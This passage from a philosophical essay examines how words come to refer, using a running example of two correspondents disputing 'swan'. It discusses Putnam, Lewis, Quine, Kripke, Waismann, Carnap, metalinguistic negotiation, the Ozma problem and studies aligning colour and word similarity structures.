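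The argument also applies to pointing. As the philosopher Azzouni notes, Putnam always begins by granting that reference must satisfy "operational" as well as "theoretical" constraints. Theoretical constraints are sentences that speakers hold true. Operational constraints connect sentences with observation, for example by requiring people to accept "a cat is on a mat" when they have certain experiences. But operational constraints apply to whole sentences, and a permutation doesn't change their truth values. If Ben points at Odette and says "that is a swan", then on the swapped interpretation "that" stands for the pelican and "swan" applies to it, so he has still said something true.

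According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, Putnam meant the result to discredit *metaphysical realism*, under which even a theory that passed every possible test could be false. He argued that a consistent theory can hardly be false if its words refer to whatever makes it true. He did not believe that his word "cat" might refer to cherries.

### The premise behind the theorem

*The Price of Inscrutability* sets out arguments of this kind in three steps. First, an interpretation succeeds if and only if it assigns the right values to whole sentences. Second, many different assignments of referents to words meet that condition. Third, what the words refer to is therefore indeterminate. The second step is mathematical, and Putnam's theorem establishes it. People who reject the conclusion have to find something besides the truth of sentences that an interpretation must get right.

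*The Price of Inscrutability* proposes that good inference needs stable referents. Someone who infers from "Odette is a swan" and "All swans are birds" that Odette is a bird relies on "swan" applying to the same things in both premises. If only the truth of sentences mattered, one could read the first premise with one permutation and the second with another. Each premise would still be true, but the reasoning would depend on an ambiguity. This is a good reason to require one interpretation for a whole argument, but it doesn't select the ordinary one, because applying the same permutation to every premise also preserves the reasoning.

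In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) accepts that a description can give a new word its reference if the words in the description already have theirs. A detective, for example, can announce that "Jack the Ripper" will stand for whoever committed certain murders. Lewis also accepts introducing a small family of new words together in this way. He sees a problem only when someone tries to introduce the entire vocabulary at once, by having its words refer to whatever makes the whole body of theory true, because then no word has a referent to start with.

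Like the detective's explanation, Ben's explanation of "swan" relied on other words, including "neck", "leg" and "Australia". If those words keep their ordinary referents, only a few harmless permutations remain. A learner who had to work out every referent at once from a body of true sentences would be in the position Lewis thinks hopeless. One could describe a text-only system as such a learner, unless its words inherit their reference from the people who wrote the text.

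### Causes, and "just more theory"

The most familiar candidate for the missing requirement is a causal connection between a word and what it refers to. Swans, not pelicans or cherries, have caused people to say "swan" for centuries, and on a causal theory of reference that history rules out the permuted interpretations.

Putnam replied that anyone who adds a causal theory of reference to science is "just adding more theory". The causal theory consists of sentences, such as "people's uses of 'cat' refer to the animals that cause them". A permutation reinterprets "refer" and "cause" along with the other terms, so these sentences are also true under the new interpretation, and adding them does not rule it out.

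Lewis, following Michael Devitt, thinks this misunderstands the proposal. An interpretation must connect "cat" with the things that cause people to say it, not just make a sentence about causes come true. A fairground ride might be open only to children over 120 centimetres tall. Reinterpreting the word "tall" could make the notice at the entrance true of a shorter child, but the child would still be under 120 centimetres.

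Putnam could ask what the critic's word "cause" refers to, then ask the same about the words in the answer. Lewis concedes that nobody can win a debate under those rules. He thinks the critic may still be right, since "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another".

This seems to me the right verdict on the "just more theory" reply, but it limits what speakers can decide. If people had made the causal theory true by deciding to use language that way, their decision would be something they said or thought, and a permutation could reinterpret it. Lewis infers that speakers don't settle by agreement how their words come to refer. Ann and Ben can agree to use "swan" for the genus *Cygnus*, but they can't settle by agreement what makes "*Cygnus*" refer to birds.

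The causal theory has more trouble with Quine's rabbit example. Whenever a swan causes Ann to say "swan", so do a stage of the swan and several of its visible parts. Davidson's two speakers on the bank don't solve this problem, because the causal chains leading back from them meet at the swan's white plumage as well as at the swan.

### More and less natural referents

Lewis preferred a requirement, taken from G. H. Merrill, on the referents themselves. Most possible classes of things are arbitrary, but a few group things that are objectively alike, and Lewis calls these more *eligible* to be referents. He ranks silver things above metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above "grue" things. "Grue" is a category invented by philosophers that includes green things examined before a certain date and blue things not examined by then. An interpretation has to balance the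 eligibility of its referents against making what people say true.

Lewis judges the referents of all the words together, so the ordinary interpretation is much better by his standard than Putnam's, even though cherries are a natural class. If "cat" applies to cherries, "purrs" has to apply to whichever cherries correspond to the purring cats, and nothing in nature distinguishes those cherries from the ones beside them.

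Lewis's proposal is much less effective against Quine's argument. In a footnote, he admits that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem "only a little, if any, less eligible" than rabbits. He accepts that some moderate indeterminacy will remain.

The class of *Cygnus* birds is surely more natural than the class of large white water birds, so eligibility alone would make "swan" in Ann's bird diary refer to Ben's birds, whatever she wrote. But she has applied the word to pelicans for years and refuses correction, which must also count toward what it refers to. Lewis would say that her usage outweighs the greater eligibility of Ben's birds. That is plausible, but he says it is vague how much usage weighs against eligibility, so if the diarist were less stubborn, the reference of "swan" might be undecided.

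Some philosophers also object to the metaphysics the proposal requires. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls it "anti-nominalism", because Lewis has to hold that classes are real and that nature divides them into arbitrary and natural ones. Putnam thought the idea sounded medieval. Lewis replied that physicists already claim to discover which properties are fundamental, and that he was only accepting their claim.

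### Taking one's own language at face value

In later lectures, Quine advised people to stop the questioning at their home language and take its words at face value. He did not look for a hidden fact that would favour rabbits over rabbit parts. An English speaker can say that "rabbit" refers to rabbits without having to justify this in a more basic language.

On this reading, to say what a foreigner's word refers to is to translate it. *Quine's Indeterminacy (2014)* explains why Quine needs this reading. He wanted to say that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits, but that one could correctly interpret his neighbour Smith as referring to cabbages, even though nothing in Smith's body or behaviour was different. These statements don't conflict if they report two workable ways of mapping Smith's words onto Quine's, but they could hardly both be true if reference were an unobservable natural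 relation.

This is sensible advice for Ann and Ben. Ben starts by taking Ann's "swan" to mean what his own does. When she writes about a pouch, he switches to a better translation, "large white water bird", because it fits what she says about pelicans. He has no comparable reason to try "swan part". But Quine's advice doesn't explain what connects a home language to the world. Someone who doubts that a text-only system's words refer to anything won't be satisfied to hear that "swan" refers to swans.

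### Plus and quus

A puzzle that Kripke published in 1982, in a book on Wittgenstein, is about how to go on using a word in new cases. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, give his example. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and somebody asks for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*:

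- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if both numbers are below 57;
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

On that suggestion you should have answered 5. Every sum you had done before fits both functions, so your past answers don't determine which one you meant. Once you have said 125, the sceptic can raise the limit to 69. If you say that adding means counting two heaps together, he can ask whether you meant counting or some variant that gives different results for large heaps. Speaks (2007), in *Wittgenstein on naming and ostensive definition*, suggests reading Wittgenstein's remarks about the two nuts as an early form of the same problem.

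The black-swan case is an ordinary version of the sceptic's problem, because Ann and Ben's past use of "swan" was compatible with both including and excluding black ones. Unlike a permutation, this difference can come up in conversation, for example if Ben mentions Australia's black swans. Similarly, the sceptic's first suggestion fails once you add 68 and 57 and get 125. But finitely many questions can't exclude every rule that diverges later.

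One reply is that you were already disposed to answer 125 before anybody asked. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so their dispositions fit a function that includes those mistakes. His own solution is that a new use counts as correct if it survives correction by a community. This gives conversation a larger role than any other view in this dispute, because correcting each other would be part of what makes it true that speakers mean one thing and not another. His solution doesn't explain why members of a community mostly use words in the same way in new cases.

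Barman and colleagues apply the puzzle to language models, treating the training text as the finite history of use. They trained several models to add numbers up to a certain length and then tested them on longer ones. Lucie-7B, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, got 98.6% of the sums within that range right. Its score fell to 13.6% on numbers one or two digits longer, and to 2.3% on numbers three or four digits longer. They also gave models a written procedure for adding. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out every step of the procedure correctly in only 24 cases.

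I doubt that the plus/quus problem predicts the models' collapse on longer sums, though Barman and colleagues say it does. Kripke's sceptic makes the same challenge to someone who has always added correctly, so the challenge would be just as strong if the models had added correctly too. The experiments do show that right answers can be poor evidence of which procedure produced them. But the models were fairly small, the largest with 70 billion parameters, so one can't infer much from the results about the strongest systems of late 2026.

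### What a permutation leaves unchanged between two speakers

If Putnam's argument works, Ann and Ben gain nothing by walking to the pond, because a permutation fits Ben's gestures as easily as his letters. The argument casts doubt on whether either one puts them in contact with the world, so it gives no reason to prefer pointing to talk.

Agreement between the two speakers is less vulnerable to this argument. Let *A* be the extension of Ann's "swan" and *B* the extension of Ben's, and apply the same permutation π to both. Because π never sends two objects to the same one, π(*A*) = π(*B*) exactly when *A* = *B*. Suppose Ann's word covered nine birds on the lake and Ben's covered six of those nine. After the permutation, hers covers nine things, his covers six of them, and they still disagree about the other three. Whatever the nine things are, Ann and Ben can find and repair that difference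 in the usual way.

A sceptic could apply a permutation to Ann's words and leave Ben's alone. Their words would then have different referents even if they accepted all the same sentences for the rest of their lives. To block this, Ben has to read Ann's words as he reads his own unless her usage gives him a reason not to. People who share a language ordinarily do this. Given that way of reading her, they can agree or disagree about "swan", and the permutation argument doesn't affect whether they do. The argument also can't show that Ann's word refers to swans while a text-only system's doesn't, because it applies equally to both.

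## Does revising a definition change what a word refers to?

The black birds in Australia affect whether Ann and Ben agree about "swan", while permutations do not. Ann held that swans are white by definition, and then Ben told her about these birds. If she revises her definition, her word may begin to refer to them, or it may have referred to them all along and she has only just found out.

### A rare bird

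In the second century the Roman poet Juvenal wrote of "a bird as rare upon the earth as a black swan". Sixteenth-century Londoners used the phrase for anything impossible, because every swan in their records was white. In January 1697 a Dutch expedition under Willem de Vlamingh sailed up a river in Western Australia and found black swans. De Vlamingh named the river Zwaanenrivier, or Swan River, so he apparently had no doubt that the Dutch word for swan applied to them.

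Ann doesn't have to follow him. She can drop "white" from her definition, keep it and deny that the birds are swans, or say that whiteness was never part of the meaning, although she used to think it was. If she once wrote to Ben that Australia has no native swans, her choice affects whether what she wrote was true.

| What Ann does | Are the Australian birds swans? | What her "swan" covered before | Her old letter |
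|---|---|---|---|
| Drops "white" and uses the word more widely | Yes, from now on | White birds only | True when she wrote it |
| Keeps "white" and refuses the name | No | White birds only | True |
| Says that whiteness was never part of the meaning | Yes, and they always were | Black birds too | False |

She will use "swan" the same way from now on whether she has dropped "white" from its meaning or denied that it ever belonged there, so Ben can't find out which she has done by asking her about birds. He could ask her about the letter. If she says it was true as she meant it, she has widened her word. If she says she was wrong about Australia, she thinks her word already covered the black birds. She could be mistaken about that, particularly if she had stipulated her own meaning for "swan" and has since forgotten.

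### Cases nobody foresaw

All three options assume that Ann's earlier use of "swan" either included the black birds or excluded them. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that a word's past use often does neither. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain this idea, which he published in 1945 as *open texture*. A word has open texture if there could be a case where its established use and all the facts together don't settle whether it applies. Waismann imagined a cat that later grows gigantic, or comes back to life after dying. English speakers have never had to decide whether such a creature would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species.

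Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people who need a boundary can set one, for example at 1.835 metres. They can't close every gap in "cat" that way, because they would have to foresee all the strange creatures that might turn up. Even technical terms have such gaps. Waismann's example was gold, which chemists could define by its spectral lines. If they then found a substance that passed every test for gold but also emitted a new kind of radiation, they would still have to decide what to call it.

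If nobody had ever considered the colour of swans, it might have been undetermined in 1696 whether the word applied to the black birds. De Vlamingh's crew would then have settled the matter, at least for Dutch speakers, by calling them swans. Shapiro and Roberts mention other ways of settling such cases. A word can acquire two senses, or speakers can coin new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother" for cases where one woman produces the egg and another carries the child.

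But Ann has considered colour, and her definition excludes the black birds. Her use of "swan" leaves open whether they are swans only if another part of that use, such as a habit of grouping birds by build, favours including them.

In a later series of papers, Waismann also doubted that we can always say whether a word's meaning has changed. People talked about time before they had sundials or hourglasses, and we can ask whether "time" acquired a new meaning when they learned to measure it. Waismann thought this question relied on "too blurred an expression", because no precise rules separate the uses that belong to the meaning of "time" from those that don't.

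Revising a definition need not change what a word refers to. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number instead of its spectrum, but they still apply the word to the same metal. Many philosophers, following Putnam and Kripke, conclude that words for natural kinds don't have open texture, because science can discover the boundaries of a kind. On that view, zoologists could discover that "swan" already applied to black swans before any European had seen one.

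Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this view, but they ask what makes a word a natural-kind term and whose intentions decide it. They also point out that people classify things for different purposes. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist has more reason to group them with oranges. If Ann's "swan" was a word for a biological kind, its boundary may well be where zoologists put it. If she used it to sort things by how they look, as people use "blonde", zoologists have no special authority over it.

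### Robot cats

Putnam tested the natural-kind view on a definition that seems much safer than Ann's, that cats are animals. He imagined people discovering that every cat that ever existed was a robot controlled from Mars. He thought they should say that cats had turned out not to be animals, rather than that there had never been any cats. If he is right, people who defined cats as animals were still referring to the robots when they used the word "cat". This corresponds to Ann's saying that whiteness was never part of the meaning.

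The example gives her less reason to say so than it may seem. Putnam's discovery is about the things people had been calling cats, so anyone who kept the old definition would have to say nobody had ever seen a cat. But the Dutch discovery was about birds that few Europeans had ever called swans or anything else, so Ann can decline to call them swans and still be right, by her definition, that she has seen hundreds of swans.

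The Australian birds are close relatives of the ones on the park pond, which is a reason to call them swans. That reason would settle the question if Ann had always used "swan" for the kind of bird that lives on the pond, whatever that kind turned out to include.

### Disbelief and failure to understand

In 1956, Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson proposed a way to tell a definition from a firm belief. They were replying to Quine, who had argued that there is no clear boundary between sentences that are true because of what their words mean and those that are true because of how the world is. In their example, someone says that a neighbour's three-year-old understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic. A hearer won't believe it, but would have to admit it was true if the child came in and explained the theory correctly.

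Now the speaker says that the three-year-old is an adult. The hearer may take this to mean that the child is unusually sensible, or has a disorder that made the body mature early. If the speaker rejects all such readings and insists that the child is simply an adult, the hearer will start to wonder what the speaker means by "adult" instead of disbelieving the claim. No child the speaker could show the hearer would prove the claim.

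One can apply the test to a Londoner in 1690 who hears a traveller say he has seen a black swan. If the Londoner calls the traveller a liar but accepts the claim once he sees the bird, he has treated whiteness as a fact about swans. If he looks at the bird and asks how anything that colour could be a swan, he has treated whiteness as part of the definition. Juvenal's line suggests that he would have reacted like the first Londoner, since he used "black swan" for an extremely rare bird, not for a contradiction. Ben could put the test to Ann by asking what evidence would persuade her that a swan could be black. If a photograph and a report on the bird's ancestry would persuade her, she may have been wrong to think that whiteness was part of her definition.

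The test is less reliable for claims that are hard to imagine. Suppose someone had said in 1900 that two events could be simultaneous for one observer and not for another. Most hearers would probably not have understood, because they assumed that two events either happen at the same time or don't. Einstein argued in 1905 that simultaneity depends on the observer's frame of reference, and physicists came to accept this.

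As Shapiro and Roberts report, Waismann remarked that "simultaneous" had only one use at the time, so Einstein can't have found the difference by studying how people used the word. A hearer's failure to understand shows what they currently take for granted, and a good enough theory can change that. Grice and Strawson could accept this, because they only needed to show that a distinction exists, even if its boundaries are unclear.

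### Questions about horses and unicorns

The logician Rudolf Carnap thought that one could find out what belongs to a speaker's definition by describing imaginary cases. In *Meaning and synonymy in natural languages* (1955), he describes a linguist studying the German of a man called Karl. The linguist first shows Karl things and notes which he will call "Hund" (dog), which he won't, and which he can't decide about. This gives the word's extension among the things nearby. Carnap also wanted to find the word's *intension*, roughly the general condition a thing must meet for Karl to be willing to apply the word to it.

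Suppose one linguist translates "Pferd" as "horse" and another as "horse or unicorn". Because there are no unicorns, both translations have the same extension, and nothing that either linguist could show Karl would decide between them. But a linguist can describe a horse-like animal with one horn in the middle of its forehead and ask whether Karl would call it a "Pferd". A yes supports the second translation and a no supports the first. It doesn't matter whether such an animal exists. Carnap points out that ordinary people easily discuss things that never happened, as in dreams, plans and fairy tales.

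Carnap also advises the linguist to ask about cases that Karl thinks nature rules out. If Karl believes that everything with one property must have another, the linguist should describe something that has the first and lacks the second. Ben could have asked Ann, for example, whether a bird like those on the pond, but black, would be a swan. He could then have discovered that they used the word differently, even if neither had heard of Australia's black swans.

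The same method can uncover the rest of her definition. Suppose ten features of a mute swan might matter to Ann, including its colour, its long neck and the absence of a pouch. A bird could have or lack these in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but if she either requires or ignores each feature, Ben needs only ten questions. In each, he describes a bird that lacks only one of the ten and asks whether it is a swan. If she says no, she requires the missing feature. He can then use a bird book to work out which species her word covers, including those neither of them has seen.

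This shortcut fails if Ann would overlook any one missing feature but not two. She will then answer yes to all ten questions, and Ben will wrongly conclude that none of the features matters. He would also have to ask about combinations of missing features.

If Ann and Ben would give the same answers about every bird that could exist, they must also agree about every bird that exists. The reverse doesn't hold, since they had agreed about every bird they had seen and still differed over black ones. Questions about imaginary cases can therefore reveal differences that pointing can't, because people can only point at things that exist.

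Carnap's linguist has to point at first because he starts without knowing any German. Carnap assumes the same of the investigator of a robot that can look at objects and read descriptions on punched cards. The investigator first finds out how the robot applies some words to objects in view, then writes descriptions using only those words. He can even use a card to ask about liquid iron at 60 °F, which the laws of physics rule out. Ann and Ben can skip the pointing because they already share the words used in the descriptions.

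Quine had objected to such claims about meaning before Carnap described his procedure. In a 1953 passage that Carnap quotes, Quine compared writing a dictionary to inferring Hercules's size from his foot. That inference could be wrong, because Hercules had some actual size. But without a definition of sameness of meaning, Quine thought, there was "nothing for the lexicographer to be right or wrong about". On this view, once a lexicographer had the extension right, the choice between "horse" and "horse or unicorn" would be a matter of convenience.

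Carnap answers that Karl's response to the one-horned animal gives the lexicographer something to be right or wrong about. This seems a good reply to the 1953 passage, but not to Quine's later argument about rabbits, since Karl could give the same answers if "Pferd" meant "undetached horse part".

A more practical difficulty is that speakers may decide on an answer only when asked. Carnap expected Karl to be unsure whether to apply "Mensch" (human being) to a creature halfway between a man and a lion, because he had probably never thought about one. In that case, Carnap says, Karl does not completely understand his own word. If someone presses him and he says no, he may be adding to his definition rather than reporting it. Ann could likewise invent a rule about black birds when Ben asks about them.

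Even a settled answer may not show what a word refers to. Carnap dealt only with words for observable properties. In Putnam's example, Twin Earth has a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical makeup. People who knew no chemistry would have called it water, and Putnam thinks they would have been wrong. If "swan" works as he says "water" does, Ben learns from his questions how Ann recognises swans, which may differ from what makes something a swan.

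### A racehorse on a list of athletes

Ann may understand all of this and still say that people *should* keep "swan" for white birds. Her dispute with Ben would then no longer be about what the word means. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call such a dispute a *metalinguistic negotiation* if the speakers conduct it by using the word rather than talking about it. They say "that's a swan" and "no, it isn't", but they disagree about how people should use "swan".

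The main example comes from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, who heard people on a sports radio programme argue over whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. In a simplified version, one speaker says Secretariat was an athlete and another says he wasn't. Both know how fast he was and which races he won, so learning more about the horse wouldn't settle the disagreement. One speaker regularly applies "athlete" to animals and the other never does.

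Plunkett and Sundell suggest that the two speakers may mean different things by "athlete". If so, each has said something true and neither has contradicted the other. The speakers still disagree, because each also recommends a way to use the word, and they can't follow both recommendations when they draw up one list. The choice matters to them because people admire those they call athletes.

An externalist could reply that "athlete" has the same meaning for both speakers, however they use it, and that one of them is wrong about horses. Plunkett and Sundell accept that this may be true, but they argue that externalists need the idea of metalinguistic negotiation anyway. They imagine a British and an American employee of a catering company arguing over whether the menu should say that burgers come with "chips". Both know that the burgers come with what Americans call French fries. It would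 be implausible to say that "chips" has a single meaning in both dialects and that one employee has got it wrong. They have to settle which use to adopt on the menu.

Plunkett and Sundell think that such negotiations are very common. Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2023), in *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations*, disagrees. The radio callers presumably thought they were talking about a horse, so if they were negotiating over a word, they were badly mistaken about what they were saying. She thinks this is too serious a mistake to attribute to so many competent speakers. She argues that people can convey a view about how to use a word in this way only if they know they mean different things by it.

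Plunkett and Sundell had already said in 2013 that ordinary speakers can't be expected to tell a dispute about a thing from a closely related dispute about a word. This is plausible for subtle cases, but it makes their claim about how common such negotiations are hard to test, since a speaker's denial would hardly count against it. Ann and Ben meet the stricter condition anyway, because once Ben has explained that his "swan" covers black birds and hers doesn't, both know they use the word differently.

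Two speakers who disagree about a definition may not know what kind of dispute they are having. Plunkett and Sundell (2023), in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, separate disputes over what a word does mean from disputes over what it should mean. If Ann claims that English speakers restrict "swan" to white birds, Ben can refute her with a dictionary. But if she claims that they ought to, the dictionary is irrelevant, and he needs to give her a reason to prefer his use.

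There can be good reasons to prefer one definition to another. In their 2013 paper, Plunkett and Sundell argue that in a biology class it is better to count tomatoes as fruit, because this groups things that belong together in nature, even if a chef has reason to group them differently. Ben could give the same reason for counting black swans as swans in letters about bird evolution. A stage designer who needed white birds for a ballet might reasonably prefer Ann's definition.

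### Learning a use and adopting it

Ann can learn which birds Ben calls swans and still use the word her own way. If their words referred to the same birds all along and Ann only had a false belief about swans, they are in semantic alignment. Otherwise, one of them has to adopt the other's use to reach alignment, which changes what that person's word refers to.

People can resist adopting a word even when they understand each other. Hansen, in *Metalinguistic Proposals*, describes a pair from Brennan and Clark's picture-matching experiment who disagreed about what to call a picture of a dog. One partner kept saying "red dog" and the other "red lab", and neither gave way until the eighth and last round, although both always knew which picture was meant. Their phrases picked out the same picture in the game even though "lab" applies to far fewer animals than "dog".

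Getting a whole community to adopt a use is much harder. Hansen cites an expert from the RAND Corporation who urged people in the early 1980s to say "keyboarding" instead of "typing", so that managers would think the skill worthy of them. In the 2015 to 2017 part of a large collection of American English, "typing" occurs 2,136 times and "keyboarding" 7 times. Ann is even less likely to persuade English speakers to stop calling the Australian birds swans.

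She and Ben need to persuade only each other, and can do that in a single exchange of letters. If she adopts his use, he should note the date, because "Australia has no native swans" would be true in the letters she wrote before the change and false in any she writes after it.

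## Can the pattern of relations among words single out their referents?

When Ann and Ben sorted out "swan", each correction relied on other words they both already understood. Suppose they had no such words and knew only how the unfamiliar words relate to each other. Piantadosi and Hill claim that the right relations among concepts determine what the concepts refer to. Two small examples show that whether relations can do this depends on the pattern they form.

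### A chain and a cycle

Ann writes to Ben about a swan, a duck and a wren, but calls them "ka", "lo" and "mi". Ben knows which three birds she has in mind but not which name belongs to which bird. She tells him that ka is larger than lo and that lo is larger than mi. Only one of the six ways to match the names with the birds makes both sentences true, so Ben can conclude that "ka" means the swan, "lo" the duck and "mi" the wren.

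Now suppose the names stand for rock, paper and scissors in the children's game, where rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock. Ann writes that ka beats lo, lo beats mi and mi beats ka.

| "Ka" | "Lo" | "Mi" | Are Ann's sentences true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | scissors | paper | Yes |
| scissors | paper | rock | Yes |
| paper | rock | scissors | Yes |
| rock | paper | scissors | No |
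| paper | scissors | rock | No |
| scissors | rock | paper | No |

Three matchings work, and Ben can't choose between them however much Ann tells him about what beats what.

A *symmetry* of a structure is a way of rearranging its items that leaves all its stated relations intact. The cycle has three symmetries: leaving every item in place, moving each item one step round, and moving each item two steps. The chain has only the first, since any other rearrangement puts a smaller bird where a larger one should be. If one matching makes every stated relation true, following it with each symmetry in turn gives all the matchings that do, so there are exactly as many successful matchings as symmetries. Mathematicians say that relations identify items only *up to a symmetry*.

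Ann can settle which name is which by explaining one of them. Once Ben knows that "ka" means rock, he can work out the other two. She could also say that "lo" is made of metal, which is true only of scissors. Either way, she needs a word that Ben understands and that isn't part of the cycle.

The chain worked only because Ben understood "larger". If Ann had written "zogs" instead, he could have read it as "is larger than" or "is smaller than", and each reading would have given a different matching. Putnam's permutations depend on reinterpreting relation words like this. But a symmetry can leave a word's referent open even when both speakers understand the relation words.

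### Explaining "left" by radio

Few English words are likely to be interchangeable, because there are so many of them and they are related in such irregular ways. But "left" and "right" come close. Suppose Ben is in radio contact with a listener on a distant planet, and there is no object they can both observe. They have worked out a common vocabulary for arithmetic, physics and chemistry, and Ben wants to explain which side is the left. The science writer Martin Gardner discussed this puzzle in 1964 and called it the Ozma problem, after Project Ozma, an early search for radio signals from other civilisations.

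To explain "left" to Ann by telephone, Ben could say that her heart is on the left, but she may have no heart, or may have one on the other side. He could transmit a drawing dot by dot, but she would have to know whether each row starts at the left. A compass needle would help only if he could tell her which end is north. When a current flows through a wire directly above the needle, the north end swings to the left of the current's direction. On Earth, the north end is the one that points towards the Arctic, which Ann can't see. Ben could define it by the direction in which a current circles round an electromagnet, but he would need the word "clockwise", which is no easier to explain than "left".

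Until 1956 physicists generally assumed that swapping left and right, as a mirror does, leaves the laws of nature unchanged. If that were true, the listener could not use any experiment Ben described to work out which was left and which was right.

Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues at the US National Bureau of Standards tested the assumption that year. They cooled radioactive cobalt to just above absolute zero and used a magnetic field to make its nuclei spin in the same direction. As the nuclei decayed, they emitted electrons mostly in the direction opposite to the spin. In a mirror image of the experiment, the electrons would mostly travel in the same direction as the spin, which doesn't happen in nature. Physicists call this the violation of *parity*, and the team announced it in January 1957.

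Ben can now send instructions, which are simplified here. The listener puts cobalt inside a strong coil of wire and stands at the end towards which most of the electrons from the nuclei fly. Seen from there, the electrons in the wire circle anticlockwise, so at the top of the coil they move to the left. The listener can work out which way is up from the planet's gravity.

The recipe gives the wrong result if the listener's planet consists of antimatter, in which every particle has the opposite charge. Antimatter cobalt decays like a mirror image of ordinary cobalt, so the listener would follow the instructions correctly and mistake right for left. The radio signals wouldn't reveal this, because matter and antimatter emit the same kind of radio waves. But physicists found in 1964 that nature isn't perfectly symmetric even if you swap both left with right and matter with antimatter. A particle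 called the long-lived neutral kaon, for example, produces positrons slightly more often than electrons. Ben can ask whether the one it produces more often is the kind found in the listener's atoms. If so, the listener is made of antimatter and should reverse the result.

Two speakers can therefore succeed by talking alone, without any object in common, but only because the same laws hold in both places and the listener can test them. Those laws already distinguished left from right in 1950, but nobody knew that then, so nobody could have used the difference to explain the words.

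The number −1 has two square roots, *i* and −*i*. If one swaps them everywhere, every true equation between complex numbers stays true. For example, (2 + *i*)(3 + *i*) = 5 + 5*i* becomes (2 − *i*)(3 − *i*) = 5 − 5*i*, which is also true. If Ann's *i* were Ben's −*i*, no calculation would reveal it, and there might not be any difference to reveal. They could agree to write complex numbers as pairs of ordinary numbers and use *i* for the pair (0, 1), but this singles out one root only if they also agree which number in a pair comes first.

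### Beetles, tomatoes and grass

Words for sensations raise a similar problem, since Ann can't show Ben her toothache or the way a tomato looks to her. Wittgenstein imagined a community in which everyone has a box and calls what is in it a "beetle", but people can look only into their own boxes. The boxes might hold different things, or things that keep changing, and some might be empty. Wittgenstein argued that if these people had an everyday use for the word, it would not be the name of a thing, because what was in the box would make no difference to how they used the word.

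He was objecting to the idea that "pain" is the name of a private object. On his view, Ann and Ben can mean the same by "pain" because they use it in the same way, in connection with injuries, groans and visits to the dentist. Someone who still thinks the word names something inside each of them will want to know whether it is the same sort of thing in both.

For colour, this is an old question. Allen's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* describes a version of Locke's thought experiment in which tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another, and vice versa. Both people call tomatoes red, because both learned the word from things like tomatoes. Their word "red" applies to the same fruits and fabrics, however those things look to them. Only a phrase such as "the way red things look to me" might refer to a different experience for each person.

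Some swaps of this kind could be detected. Suppose Ann's experiences of red and green were swapped and all her others stayed the same. An orange would then look more like grass to her than like a tomato, and Ben could discover this by asking. To escape detection, a swap has to be a symmetry, meaning that it preserves all the similarities between colours.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, looked for such differences in people's judgments of 93 colours. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people to judge how different the colours in a pair looked. Nobody judged more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time and estimated how different the colours in every pair looked to each pooled group.

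They then tried to match one group's colours with another's without using the labels. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the difference between colours *i* and *j* for the first group, *D*′ the corresponding differences for the second, and π a way of matching the colours. In its simplest form, the method looks for the π that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ [*D*(*i*, *j*) − *D*′(π(*i*), π(*j*))]²

The actual method also allows partial matches, in which one colour corresponds to several others with different probabilities. The researchers ran the search 200 times from different starting points, kept the best result and only then checked whether it had paired each colour with itself. They repeated this for 20 random pairs of groups.

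| Groups compared | Right colour ranked first | Right colour in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Similarities alone were thus enough to find the right colour, or come close, within either population but not between the two. Yet the two populations' sets of differences looked alike by the usual measure, correlation, which was 0.66 between a typical and a colour-blind group in the example the researchers describe in detail. They suggest that the matching failed because reds and greens look alike to most of the colour-blind participants.

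This is good evidence against a swap that disturbs the similarities, at least if it affected most people in one group, since the method would then have matched one group's tomatoes with the other's grass. It is not evidence against a swap that preserves the similarities, and it doesn't rule out that Ann's colour experiences are entirely unlike Ben's but form the same pattern. Kawakita and colleagues accept this, and call a structural match necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. An earlier paper, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), used the same method to compare typical people's judgments with those of the language model GPT-4. The paper reports a match for 91.4% of the colours, but few people would conclude that tomatoes look red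 to GPT-4.

Pooling the answers also hides differences between individuals. In a University of Tokyo press release, the researchers acknowledged that they could say nothing about these differences, and estimated that reliably comparing two people would require more than 4,000 judgments from each. There is some reason to expect such differences, since Zimnicki and Rogers note in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception* that researchers have found them in many aspects of colour perception.

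### Matching words with pictures

If similarities can match one group's colours with another's, they might also match words with things. Language models assign each word or longer text a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and image models do the same for pictures. In these embeddings, pictures of cats are closer to pictures of dogs than to pictures of aeroplanes, just as the word "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "aeroplane". A learner who knew enough of these similarities among words and among pictures might be able to work out which word goes with which pictures without ever seeing a labelled picture.

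Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, tested whether the information needed to match words to their referents exists. They derived one set of similarities, among words, from a huge collection of web text, and another, among kinds of object, from about nine million images, based on which kinds appeared together. They then scored many ways of pairing the words with the kinds of object, some nearly right and others badly wrong, by how well the two sets of similarities agreed under each.

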